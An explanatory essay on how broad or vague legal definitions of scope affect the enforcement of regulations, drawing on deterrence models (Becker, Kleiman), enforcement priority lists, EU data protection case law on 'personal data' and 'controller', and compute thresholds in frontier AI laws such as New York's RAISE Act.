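# How the breadth of legal definitions affects the enforcement of AI safety rules

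## What a legal definition of scope does

The scope of a regulatory law is the set of things, activities and persons to which its duties apply. Almost every such law sets its scope near the front, in a list of definitions and, usually, an article headed "scope". Some laws cover a single trade, while others cover nearly every organisation in a country. Legislators now writing safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose a scope somewhere between those two. One worry is that regulators will enforce a very broad law weakly or arbitrarily, because it covers more conduct than they could ever police.

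A retirement rule for pilots shows how a scope clause works. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) condenses the rule, which US aviation regulators adopted in 1959, into one line: "No person may pilot a commercial airplane after his sixtieth birthday." The material scope is the activity the rule covers, piloting a commercial airplane. The personal scope is the people it binds, those past their sixtieth birthday. The duty is to stop flying. An inspector who wants to ground a pilot must first check whether the flight was commercial and how old the pilot was. If either the flight or the pilot's age falls outside the rule, the inspector has no case under it, however badly the pilot flew. Deleting the word "commercial" would extend the rule to people past their sixtieth birthday who fly small planes as a hobby, without changing the duty.

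Larger laws usually add a territorial scope, and many sort the people they bind into classes with different duties. They also define their key terms in a separate list that all the later articles rely on, so widening one definition widens every duty that uses the term.

### Breadth and vagueness

A law's breadth is how much falls within its scope, and its vagueness is uncertainty about whether a given case does. People, including judges, often confuse the two. In *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, the philosopher David Lanius calls an expression vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and general (that is, broad) if it applies to a wide variety of cases. Neither property implies the other, so a definition can be broad, vague, both or neither.

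The age-60 rule is narrow and clear. Another of Diver's versions bans any commercial pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". That rule is also narrow, since it concerns only commercial pilots, but it is vague, because two examiners could look at the same pilot's heart readings and disagree about the risk. "Immorality is prohibited", also Diver's, is both broad and vague. A US statute that makes it a crime to destroy "any record, document, or tangible object" in order to obstruct a federal investigation is broad and clear. It covers an enormous number of things, and almost anyone can recognise a tangible object.

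*Extremely Broad Laws* (Brennan-Marquez, 2019) recounts a well-known muddle over that last statute. Congress passed it after the Enron accounting scandal to stop corporate fraud, but prosecutors used it against a boat captain named Yates, who had realised that the authorities were investigating the catch and told the crew to throw undersized fish overboard. The maximum sentence was 20 years. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Yates. The lead opinion treated the phrase as ambiguous and confined it to objects that people use to record or preserve information. Justice Kagan, dissenting, replied that the provision "is very broad. It is also very clear." Brennan-Marquez thinks Kagan had the stronger argument about the language, and that the majority was objecting to the statute's reach. If so, the case is also a warning to drafters that broad wording may not stay clear, even if it looks perfectly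 clear when written, because a court that dislikes the results can create an exception that nobody could have found in the text.

Brennan-Marquez uses chess to distinguish vagueness from breadth. "Don't bring your queen out too early" is vague, but context helps, because a strong player looking at the board can say whether it is too early. "Never exchange your queen for a bishop" is clear from the start, and more context creates a problem, because eventually there will be a game in which the exchange forces checkmate and following the advice would be foolish. The complaint is therefore vagueness when people disagree about what a rule covers, and breadth when they agree that it covers something but think it should not.

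The two also do different kinds of damage. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the costs of an uncertain scope: some companies comply with more than they need to out of caution, others comply with too little by accident and face punishment for it, and the public pays for extra litigation and for weaker protection. With a broad law people may know perfectly well that it covers them. What Brennan-Marquez fears is the discretion it hands to officials, who can find a breach almost anywhere and so can pick whom to pursue. (The cases behind that fear come mostly from criminal law. A regulator that mainly writes letters to companies is a less frightening thing than a police force, though the freedom to pick is similar.)

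Drafters cannot eliminate vagueness from law, as Endicott (1997) argues in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*. The standard illustration is the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imaginary rule against vehicles in the park, which Schauer (2008) revisits in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. A car is in the clear core of the rule, while a bicycle or a pair of roller skates is among the borderline cases that Hart called the penumbra. Lanius adds that almost any word has endless *possible* borderline cases, but it is the number of *actual* ones that burdens a legal system. A vague definition therefore causes few enforcement problems if no real company is a borderline case.

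Legislators sometimes use vague terms deliberately. Lanius argues that this saves them time and leaves hard decisions to judges and officials who will see the facts. Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, holds that open-ended evaluative terms work best where there is good reason to expect officials and the public to read them the same way, and worst where there is good reason to doubt it.

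### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule can be narrow and clear and still apply to the wrong people. Suppose a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is meant to prevent dangerous driving. An alert driver doing 60 on a dry, empty road breaks it while endangering almost nobody, so the rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases that don't pose the risk it is meant to prevent. It is also under-inclusive, because it misses some cases that do pose that risk, such as a drowsy driver who obeys the limit by doing 50 in fog and may kill someone. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, regards this as the normal condition of rules, since each one is a generalisation that stands in for its purpose. An officer who can ticket drivers for exceeding 55 may measure their speed, but may not decide that 55 is the wrong limit for that road on that day.

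Schauer notes that larger categories are more likely both to include cases they should leave out and to leave out cases they should include. This is the main link between breadth and over-inclusion, but a very broad law is not over-inclusive if the danger it addresses is just as widespread.

Over-inclusion can also be intentional. Gilbert (2015) calls a rule "insincere" when, for example, the rule-maker wants traffic to move at 55 but posts a limit of 45. A driver ticketed for doing 50 on that road has broken the rule without doing anything the rule-maker minded.

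Officials can correct a rule that is too broad more easily than one that is too narrow. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule and seems a modest step. Using the same sign to throw out a bear widens the rule and looks much more like an official making up law. Schauer warns that this impression depends on how one ranks wrongful uses of power against wrongful failures to use it. A legislature that expects sensible officials therefore has some reason to draft too broadly and let them hold back. But the law's real limits then depend on officials' habits, so people subject to the law cannot find those limits by reading it.

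Diver wants a rule to have words with an agreed meaning ("transparency"), be easy to use ("accessibility"), and match the rule-maker's purpose ("congruence"), but argues that a closer match means losing some of the other qualities. The age-60 rule scores high on the first two, but it grounds many fit pilots and may leave some unfit ones flying. A third version of the pilot rule, made of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and more, might match the risk much better but would be cumbersome to apply. Diver sketches an experiment in which people apply a rule to a set of imaginary cases. Their agreement with one another measures transparency, their agreement with the rule-maker's own answers measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. Diver admits that these would be expensive proxies, but they show that the qualities are separate. For example,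 people would agree perfectly on how to apply a rule that barred every pilot whose surname ends in a vowel, even though the rule would have nothing to do with safety.

### The parts of enforceability

Enforceability is how far a regulator can detect breaches, decide cases in reasonable time, treat like cases alike, defend its decisions in court and so bring about compliance. Each of these could be measured separately, and the speed limit example again illustrates failure.

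| Part | What to measure | Failure on a road with a 55 mph limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of breaches that come to the regulator's notice | A thousand drivers speed and police notice five |
| Time to decision | Time from complaint or opening of a case to a final decision | A ticket takes three years to resolve |
| Consistency | Difference in outcome between similar cases | One town fines drivers at 56, the next only at 70 |
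| Survival in court | Share of challenged decisions that judges uphold | Judges throw out half the tickets |
| Resulting compliance | Change in the behaviour of those whom the law binds | Traffic moves as fast as it did before the limit |

Enforcement is *weak* if it detects too few violations, takes too long to reach decisions or produces too little compliance. It is *arbitrary* if it treats similar cases differently or its decisions don't survive in court. These failures can occur separately. A police force that stops almost nobody but treats every driver it stops the same way is weak without being arbitrary. A force that issues many tickets, mainly to out-of-town cars, is arbitrary even if it slows traffic.

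Some of these are much harder to measure than others. Case files record the time to decision. Measuring detection requires an estimate of all the breaches that nobody reported, which a count of fines cannot provide. Compliance is the purpose of the rules and probably the hardest to measure, since behaviour changes for reasons other than the law. Court results also need careful interpretation, because people challenge only some decisions and a regulator can lose on a new legal question without having acted arbitrarily.

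### The GDPR and frontier AI laws

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has a very broad scope. It governs the processing of personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This definition has covered more in practice as computers have collected more data. "Processing" includes almost anything one can do with data, such as collecting, storing, consulting or erasing it. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. Dentists with patient lists and social networks are both controllers. The law does not cover a private person keeping an address book at home, and police work on crime comes under separate rules. The law does cover a company with no office in the EU if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. Independent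 national regulators, called data protection authorities, enforce the law. EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, the EU's own summary of the law, describes a "one-stop shop" in which a company active in several member states deals only with the authority in the state of its main establishment, and that authority cooperates with the others. In 2025 the EU adopted further procedural rules to make cross-border cases faster and more consistent.

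The GDPR was adopted on 27 April 2016, but organisations had to comply only from 25 May 2018, so the enforcement data span about eight and a half years. The law's central definition, "personal data", is still in dispute. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October 2026 the member states agreed to defend the existing wording in talks over a package of amendments to EU digital law.

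Frontier AI laws, by contrast, are meant to cover only a few products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can support many applications. The EU's AI Act has a similar category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for it. In the United States, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois. To decide which models a duty covers, a drafter needs a measurable trigger, usually training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single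 step such as one multiplication). New York's RAISE Act applies to models above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives two reasons for counting operations: capability tends to rise with compute, and developers can estimate the figure before training starts.

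Even when a law has a clear trigger, a company can know that the law covers its model and still be unsure what it requires. The same New York Act requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework for their frontier models (New York State Senate, *Section 1421 Transparency requirements*, 2026). Its definition of "catastrophic risk" starts from "a foreseeable and material risk" (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026), and reasonable people will disagree about what is foreseeable.

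The American laws are also very new. California's has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), while New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's takes effect either at the start of 2027 or later that year. Anyone who wants years of casework on how well a definition works when regulators apply it has to look at data protection.

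## How a broad scope can weaken enforcement, and when it need not

Casework can show that a regulator punishes few breaches, but there are several possible reasons for this. Blaming the breadth of the law requires an explanation of how covering more firms would change what happens to each one. Research on law enforcement offers an explanation, but most of it concerns crimes like burglary and offences like illegal parking, and companies may behave differently.

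### Deterrence as a calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by doing so than by spending their time and money on something else. The expected loss depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average result, multiplies the two. A one-in-ten chance of a fine of 100 therefore deters it as much as a certain fine of 10. If the breach is worth 11, the firm will go ahead in both cases.

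Becker then points out that convictions cost money, so keeping the probability of conviction at a given level gets more expensive as offences multiply. A one-in-ten chance takes 10 convictions when there are 100 offences, and 100 convictions when there are 1,000. Becker therefore argues that some offenders should usually go unpunished.

Becker showed that if offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously, because raising fines costs the state very little, while expanding the police costs a lot. But the studies of seven serious crimes that Becker cites usually found that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If companies are similar, doubling the fine does not fully make up for halving the probability of conviction.

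### Enforcement overload

In Becker's model, the authorities can achieve any probability of conviction by spending enough. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, instead assumes that they can handle only a limited number of cases. As more people offend, each offender's risk of punishment falls, which leads still more people to offend. Kleiman calls this "enforcement swamping". The result is enforcement overload, where breaches so outnumber the cases a regulator can handle that each offender's risk of sanction is too low to deter.

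Suppose a firm gains 10 by breaking a rule and the fine is 100. The regulator can handle 50 cases a year and picks them at random from the firms in breach. If the law covers 1,000 firms and all of them break the rule, each has a 5% risk of a fine. The expected fine is 5, which is less than the gain, so breaking the rule pays. If the law covers only 400 firms, the risk is 12.5% when all of them break the rule and higher when fewer do. The expected fine is then at least 12.5, which is more than the gain, so breaking the rule never pays.

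The expected fine is the number of cases times the fine, divided by the number of breaches. Setting that equal to the gain gives the tipping point:

tipping point = cases × fine ÷ gain = 50 × 100 ÷ 10 = 500 breaches

A firm does better by breaking the rules when there are more than 500 breaches, and by complying when there are fewer. Below 500, each firm that stops breaking the rules increases the risk to those that continue.

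The 1,000-firm law can still work. If all the other firms comply, the only firm that breaks the rule is certain to pay 100 for a gain of 10. Universal breach and universal compliance are both stable, so the outcome depends heavily on how many firms comply at the start. Kleiman imagines the same car park in Boston, where everyone parks illegally, and in Minneapolis, where nobody does. A new law that makes a common business practice an offence overnight starts near universal breach.

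The regulator's load also depends on the number of breaches, which can be far smaller than the number of firms in scope. If 600 of the 1,000 firms would comply out of conscience or habit, the other 400 cannot push the number of breaches past 500. A law could cover a million firms without overloading the regulator if nearly all of them would have complied anyway.

When too many firms would break the rule if they could get away with it, narrower scope, more capacity and higher fines are substitutes. Any of them can rule out the bad outcome, and so can a bit of each:

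| Change | Firms in scope | Cases a year | Fine | Tipping point | Expected fine if all are in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5 |
| Narrower scope | 400 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 12.5 |
| More capacity | 1,000 | 125 | 100 | 1,250 | 12.5 |
| Higher fines | 1,000 | 50 | 250 | 1,250 | 12.5 |
| A bit of each | 700 | 60 | 120 | 720 | 10.3 |

Narrowing the scope gives up whatever protection the law offered against the other 600 firms. Extra enforcement capacity costs money, though perhaps only for a while. Kleiman notes that once drivers have started parking legally, most of the additional ticket-writers can move on to the next car park. Raising fines may cost less, but the law may cap them, and a company cannot pay more than it has. A firm facing a fine of 250 will probably spend more on lawyers than one facing 100, which makes each case slower.

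### Slow cases and pointless cases

The number of cases a regulator can handle depends on its budget and on how the law is worded. Diver, loosely following Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), sorts the effects of a rule's precision into four groups: how many people comply, how over- or under-inclusive the rule is, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. Clear wording tends to raise compliance and make cases cheaper, but also to cost more to write.

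Suppose the 50 cases take 20 working days each. If a vague definition lets every firm argue about whether the law covers it, and each case then takes 40 days, the regulator can handle only 25. The tipping point falls to 250 firms, so even the 400-firm law can overload the regulator. A narrow law with vague wording can therefore do as badly as a broad one with clear wording. Busy agencies seem to know this. Of the four US agencies Diver studied, the mine safety regulator had the most cases and also the most transparent standard for setting penalties.

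Regulators can also waste cases on harmless conduct when a law is broad. In *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan (2002, first published 1982) object to regulators who impose uniform requirements on workplaces where those requirements make no sense. They also present the regulator's defence, which is that workplaces vary so much that a manual with a rule to suit every hazard would need a truck to carry it. The agency therefore simplifies, and some of its rules reach too far. An employer can apply for a waiver, but the agency doesn't let inspectors grant one on the spot, because people might manipulate or bribe them.

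That caution can take inspectors' time away from harmful breaches. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 breaches do no harm. An inspector who has to treat all breaches alike will spend about 30 of the 50 cases on harmless ones. If allowed to ignore those, the inspector can spend all 50 cases on the 400 harmful breaches, which raises the risk for each firm responsible to 12.5%, the same as under the narrower law.

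Regulators can get a similar result more formally by granting exemptions. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) give that name to decisions that lift or limit an obligation. They accept that these decisions can save public resources, but warn that too much freedom to make them can give businesses undue influence over the law.

### Announcing an order of priority

The overload argument assumes that the regulator picks cases at random. In theory, a regulator that announces an order of priority can deter a large population with very few cases.

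Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) uses an example of two people, Al and Bob, to show how authorities with limited capacity can enforce a rule by announcing whom they will punish first. Complying costs each person $10, the penalty is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a one-in-two chance of the penalty. The expected cost is $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both break it. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al when both offend, Al faces a certain $15 penalty and complies. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he complies too. The authorities punish nobody and need no extra capacity. The same reasoning extends to any number of people ranked on a list, because nobody wants to be the highest-ranked offender.

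The regulator in the worked example doesn't need all 1,000 firms to reason their way down a list like that, which would be a lot to ask. It can announce that all of this year's 50 cases will come from 400 named firms. Each of the 400 then faces a risk of at least 12.5% if it breaks the rules, so it does better to comply. The regulator names another 400 firms the next year and the last 200 the year after, while promising to pursue any relapse in an earlier group first. After three years, 50 cases a year are enough to keep all 1,000 firms in compliance. During each step, the list has the same effect as a narrower scope, without the legislature having to narrow the law.

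Graduated sanctions fit into this scheme. A regulator starts with advice and warnings, then penalizes firms that continue despite them. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called this approach responsive regulation. A warning letter costs far less than a full case, so the regulator can reach many more than 50 firms. But a purely self-interested firm will heed the letter only if ignoring it moves the firm up the list. Braithwaite (2018) therefore combines responsive regulation with Kleiman's concentration of deterrence in a larger strategy that also includes restorative justice and social support.

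Kleiman's practical examples are a probation programme called HOPE and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point. They suggest that the method can work on people whom officials know by name, but they do not show that it works on a thousand companies.

### What the list depends on

Reliable detection matters most. Suppose a firm gains 10 by breaking the rule and is fined 100 if caught, but breaches are so well hidden that a full investigation uncovers only one in 20. Even the firm at the top of the regulator's priority list then has an expected fine of 5, so it breaks the rule. Narrowing the law to cover only that firm would not help. With this gain and fine, no order of priority can deter firms unless investigations uncover more than one breach in ten.

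The regulator also has to be able to check with little effort that firms at the top of its list are still complying. Otherwise, it never frees up capacity for firms further down. A parking attendant can check by walking past the cars, but an auditor might need as long to confirm that a company is complying as to prove that it isn't. Kleiman admits that concentrating enforcement helps less when offences are hard to observe, and gives drunk driving as an example where surveillance can be expensive.

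The threat also has to be credible. Kleiman warns that bluffing undermines credibility, although whether a threat is a bluff depends partly on how many people believe it. An authority that can ticket 10% of cars is bluffing if it declares the whole car park a zero-tolerance zone, but one that can ticket 70% may not be, if the warning deters the other 30%. A regulator can also lose credibility unintentionally. If a scandal breaks at firm number 700 and ministers demand action, the regulator may drop its work on the firms at the top of its list, and those firms will learn that it doesn't keep to the order.

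Firms also have to know about the threat, so a secret list deters nobody until they work out what is on it. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of programmes against violent and other crime, treats direct communication with the people concerned as a key part of focused deterrence.

The regulator must also be free to decline cases. If the law obliges it to act on every complaint, as the GDPR does in some form, complainants strongly influence the order in which it takes cases. Suppose that complaints take up 40 of the 50 cases and fall at random among the 1,000 firms, so that every firm faces a 4% risk. The other 10 cases can raise that risk to the required level for only about 160 firms at a time, instead of nearly 500.

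Richard Thomas (2024), in *Getting the Best Outcomes*, draws on his experience as UK Information Commissioner to argue that data protection authorities must be "Selective to be Effective". He would put leadership and guidance first, enforcement second and individual complaints last, and would consider passing complaints to a separate ombudsman. The advice comes from a think tank partly funded by companies, which have an obvious interest in a regulator that prefers guidance to fines, but the arithmetic about complaints is correct regardless of the source.

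Private lawsuits could upset the list in the same way, since claimants have no reason to follow it. Landes and Posner say in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that their economic comparison of public and private enforcement can help explain practices such as officials' freedom not to enforce.

Offenders may not weigh the gain against the likely punishment at all. Kleiman calculates that an average US burglary in 2001 earned the burglar less than $300 and led to an average of 36 days behind bars, which is less than $10 per day served. Few people would accept those terms if offered them directly, yet there were more than two million burglaries that year. Kleiman's explanations include overconfidence, beliefs about the risk that are slow to change, and the fact that most burglaries go unpunished. Richard Thomas cites research by Christopher Hodges and others that finds deterrence weak in organisations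 too, even though companies have lawyers and accountants and are presumably better at calculating the risks.

This doubt weakens the case against breadth at least as much as it weakens the priority list. If firms comply for reasons that have little to do with the risk of a fine, a broad scope cannot do much harm by lowering that risk.

### Who goes to the top of the list

The deterrence argument holds whatever order the firms are put in. Kleiman remarks that a parking authority could start with the lowest licence plate numbers and get the same result. A minister could put hostile newspapers at the top of the list and party donors at the bottom, and deterrence would work equally well. When all 1,000 firms are in breach, each fine can be lawful on its own facts even if the choice of whom to fine is corrupt, and a newspaper that appeals will find it hard to deny the breach.

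Officials can also choose the wrong firms to pursue without being corrupt. An official who wants to close 50 cases a year has a reason to pick small firms that won't fight, even if large ones do more harm.

According to W. Robert Thomas (2024), the usual defence of enforcement discretion is that the state cannot respond to every violation and so must decide where to spend its resources. That is a good argument for letting someone choose, but it doesn't establish how they should choose. *Channeling Police Discretion* blames arbitrary and racially discriminatory policing on the breadth of American criminal law and the discretion it creates. The same paper proposes focused deterrence as a remedy because it could make police discretion more principled. The proposal makes sense if officials choose the targets for stated reasons that outsiders can check. For example, if a regulator promises to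 start with the firms holding the most sensitive records, anyone can notice when it doesn't.

American officials have sometimes openly declined to enforce a law. The Cato Institute's *On Not Enforcing the Law* recalls that Thomas Jefferson refused to enforce the Alien and Sedition Acts because he believed them unjust and unconstitutional. Under President Johnson, the government's antitrust lawyers published guidelines saying that they would not sue over small mergers, although the Supreme Court had repeatedly held similar mergers unlawful. Companies could at least read those guidelines, but the officials had in effect rewritten the scope of the law, because a firm that is permanently promised immunity has no reason to comply. A firm at the bottom of a list of enforcement priorities still has a reason, since it knows that its turn will come once the firms above it comply.

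Courts provide only a partial check. Diver finds US judges very tolerant of vague or private policies on whom to prosecute. Judges are stricter about inspections, for which the Supreme Court has required most agencies to follow a plan with neutral criteria. Diver explains some of the tolerance by noting that the best use of scarce prosecutors depends on so many factors that a simple public rule would often assign them to the wrong cases. So a short public rule, applied the same way to everyone, makes a priority list fair but can make it less effective at finding the worst offenders.

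### Why legislators still choose breadth

Firms can avoid a narrow law by reorganising so that it no longer applies to them. Suppose that the 400-firm law covers only companies with a certain corporate structure, that reorganising costs a firm 5, and that complying costs it the 10 it would have gained from the breach. Every firm will reorganise rather than comply. The regulator will find no breaches, but the public will not benefit, because firms will continue the conduct the law was meant to stop. A broader definition that covers both structures prevents this, and may also save firms the legal fees of reorganising.

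Technical change produces the same kind of gap even when nobody is trying to evade the law. A statute that lists particular machines or methods will miss whatever replaces them. The legislature can amend it, but Diver points out that amendment is costly and that the harm continues in the meantime. Legislators who expect the technology to change quickly therefore have good reason to describe the conduct in general terms from the start. Schauer's point that officials can narrow a rule more easily than they can widen it also favours breadth.

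Both arguments are about what a law should be able to reach. They don't require every duty to bind everyone within reach. Lynskey (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Complete and effective data protection*. Lynskey thinks that extending data protection law to more kinds of activity appears justified, since more of life now involves data, but that too little attention has gone to whom the law should bind, and in what circumstances. The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted broadly whom the law binds, in the name of "effective and complete" protection, and Lynskey argues that trying to make protection complete may make the law less effective.

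### Telling breadth from low capacity

With 1,000 firms and 50 cases, the problem could be described as too many firms or too few cases, and the formula supports both descriptions equally. Whether breadth is to blame depends on how much harm the extra 600 firms' breaches do. If they do little, the legislature could exclude those firms and lose almost nothing, so it is fair to blame breadth. If they are as harmful as other firms' breaches, excluding those firms would only hide the problem, and the regulator needs more capacity or larger fines.

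Several observations could help to decide between the two:

| What to look at | Sign that breadth is to blame | Sign that low capacity is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| What takes up staff time | Mostly breaches that do little harm | Mostly serious breaches, which staff reach late |
| Regulators with the same law and different budgets | Extra staff go mainly on minor cases, and serious ones fare little better | Better-funded regulators do clearly better on serious cases |
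| A court ruling or amendment that widens the scope, with no change in budget | Enforcement gets worse against firms that the law already covered | Enforcement against those firms was already poor |
| A narrower law in the hands of a regulator of similar size | That regulator does much better | That regulator does about as badly |

The widening of scope is probably the most useful of these, because researchers can follow the same firms before and after the change. This requires a regulator whose budget and procedures stayed the same over the period, which may be hard to find. Comparisons between regulators are easier to find but harder to interpret, since a well-funded authority may also face larger companies or stricter courts.

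Some results would count against both explanations. If a regulator has spare staff and still fines nobody, it may lack the will to enforce. If most of the delay comes after the investigation ends, the cause is more likely to be procedure or litigation. If staff spend their time arguing about whether the law applies at all, the problem is its vagueness.

Arbitrary selection needs a separate test, because a regulator with ample capacity can still choose its targets badly. The obvious test is to compare firms that committed similar breaches and check whether the regulator's stated priorities explain why it treated them differently. If the regulator has never stated any priorities, it is harder to show that its choices weren't arbitrary.

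Counts of fines are the easiest evidence to find, but they are hard to interpret. In the worked example, the regulator of 1,000 firms issues 50 fines a year if every firm breaks the rule and none if every firm obeys it.

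## How data protection law came to cover almost everything

The EU took the GDPR's definition of personal data, with few changes, from a 1995 directive. The first data protection laws date from the 1970s, when the main worry was that an organisation would build up files on people and combine them. The definition now covers far more, both because computers collect more data and because courts have read it broadly.

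### The parts of the definition

Data are personal if they are information, they relate to a person, and that person is living and either identified or identifiable. Data protection law does not cover data that fail even one of these conditions.

Almost anything counts as information under data protection law, whether or not it is private, sensitive or even true. Lynskey gives the example of an academic article with invented sources, which its supposed author had ChatGPT write. British courts at first tried to limit the law to information that was private or significantly biographical, but the EU's Court of Justice took a much wider view.

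The Court once read the words "relating to" narrowly. In 2014 it held that the legal analysis behind officials' decisions on several immigrants' applications was not the applicants' personal data. It reasoned in part that people have a right to see their data so that they can check and correct them, and an applicant cannot correct a legal argument.

Three years later the Court heard the case of Peter Nowak, who had failed an Irish accountancy exam and wanted to see his script. It held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The script was linked to Nowak in all three ways: the answers reflected what he knew, the examiners used them to judge his fitness for the profession, and the result could affect his career. Even the examiner's comments were his personal data. The Court added that information can be personal data even if some of the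 rights that follow would be awkward to apply. It did not let candidates use the right of correction to fix their wrong answers. The 2014 ruling now looks like an anomaly.

Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The Breyer case of 2016 concerned German government websites that logged their visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that internet providers assign to connections. The websites' operator could not tell which visitor was using an address, but the internet provider could. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the operator if it had a legal way to obtain the missing information, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack.

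Since the test depends on technology, data can be anonymous when someone collects them and become personal later, "just sitting there", as Purtova (2018) notes in *The law of everything*. Data that people call anonymous can also be personal data in law. In anonymous peer review, for example, authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, but the journal's editor knows both, so the reviews are personal data.

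Only the requirement that the data relate to a living person has kept roughly its old limits. Companies and the dead have no personal data, although a dead woman's medical file may count as her son's personal data if it shows that he has inherited an illness.

### Weather on a monitored street

Purtova's best-known example of how broad these readings are is Stratumseind, a nightlife street in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. A partnership of public bodies and companies gathered data there to help anticipate, prevent and calm antisocial behaviour. The data came from many sources and included hourly rainfall and wind speed and direction.

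Purtova argues that even the weather readings could be personal data. A rainfall figure is information, and it relates to the people on the street by its purpose, because the project uses it to assess and influence how they behave. They are identifiable because the project can combine the figure with data from other sensors that may single them out.

Identifiability is the weakest step in the argument. A rain gauge cannot identify anyone, so the argument depends entirely on the other sensors. But Purtova expects identification to become easier and "smart" surroundings to use more kinds of data to influence people. If so, more data will pass both tests.

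Dalla Corte's answer, which Lynskey takes up, is that information which relates to people only through its use need not be personal throughout its life. Data on a vehicle's performance are not personal until someone uses them to judge the driver. The same reasoning can follow a single rainfall reading from one user to the next:

| Use of the reading | Does it relate to a person? | Is it personal data? |
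|---|---|---|
| A weather station records 4 mm of rain in an hour | No | No |
| The street's operators combine it with camera data to predict which visitors will cause trouble | Yes, by its purpose | Yes, if the cameras can single people out |
| A climate researcher averages it with ten years of other readings | No | No |

This narrows the definition in practice. It keeps the weather station and the climate researcher outside the law's scope, which seems right. But it also makes the definition harder to apply, because an inspector can no longer tell from the data alone whether the law covers them and has to find out what each holder does with them.

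Purtova would keep the definition broad, because if all data can affect people, all data should trigger some protection. But Purtova objects to attaching the same intensive duties to every use of data. In 2018, Purtova predicted that a law that did this would become impossible to obey, and that people would ignore it or think it unreasonable. Purtova proposes eventually dropping the distinction between personal and other data, and adjusting the level of protection to the situation.

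### Whom the law binds

The Court has interpreted "controller" just as broadly. Bodil Lindqvist, a catechist in a Swedish church, put short descriptions of her colleagues on the church's website as coursework for an evening computing class. Prosecutors charged her with illegal data processing. The law exempts purely personal or household activities, but in 2003 the Court held that the exemption did not cover a web page open to an indefinite number of people. It later refused the same exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath.

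Lindqvist wrote the descriptions herself, but in Google Spain (2014), Google argued that its search engine linked to pages without distinguishing those that contained personal data from those that didn't. The Advocate General, a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges rule, suggested that controllers should have some real awareness of what personal data they process and why. The judges disagreed because Google decided the purposes and means of its own searches, and because a broad definition was meant to give individuals "effective and complete protection".

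Three later rulings extended joint responsibility to bodies that may never see the data:

- The operator of a Facebook fan page became a joint controller in June 2018, because the page enabled Facebook to place cookies on visitors' devices and the operator chose the criteria for statistics about them.
- The Jehovah's Witnesses became one in July 2018, because the community organised and encouraged door-to-door preaching, during which its members took notes on the people they met.
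- The online clothes shop Fashion ID became one in 2019, because it had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The shop was responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

In a later case, Advocate General Bobek imagined someone in a pub showing a few friends an email with a rude remark about a neighbour. The person showing the email would become a controller under the GDPR. The European Commission's lawyers accepted that even such incidental processing triggers the law, and struggled to explain its limits.

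The timing of these rulings makes it difficult to use them to test whether breadth weakens enforcement. The fan page ruling came eleven days after the GDPR began to apply, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the new fines, powers and procedures that arrived at almost the same time.

### Complete protection and effective protection

Lynskey accepts the law's broad material scope because almost any data can threaten people's rights if misused. For example, legal protection should apply once officials use weather data to judge whether a person is likely to commit a crime.

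This broad material scope becomes a problem when combined with an equally broad personal scope. The GDPR binds nearly everyone involved in processing personal data, and it distinguishes little between a multinational and a corner shop. Yet many of its duties are written for an organisation that has a central file, can search and change it, and has staff to record what happens to it.

Some controllers therefore cannot do what the law requires. As a joint controller, a student society with a Facebook fan page has to give visitors access to their data and correct or delete that data on request, but Facebook holds it. The society also has to agree with Facebook on who is responsible for what, which in practice means accepting Facebook's terms. Meta, Facebook's owner, promises in those terms to handle such requests, so the society depends on Meta's goodwill to comply. Mahieu and Van Hoboken wrote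 a mock privacy notice for websites in this position, which includes the line "We do not know what Facebook does with the data."

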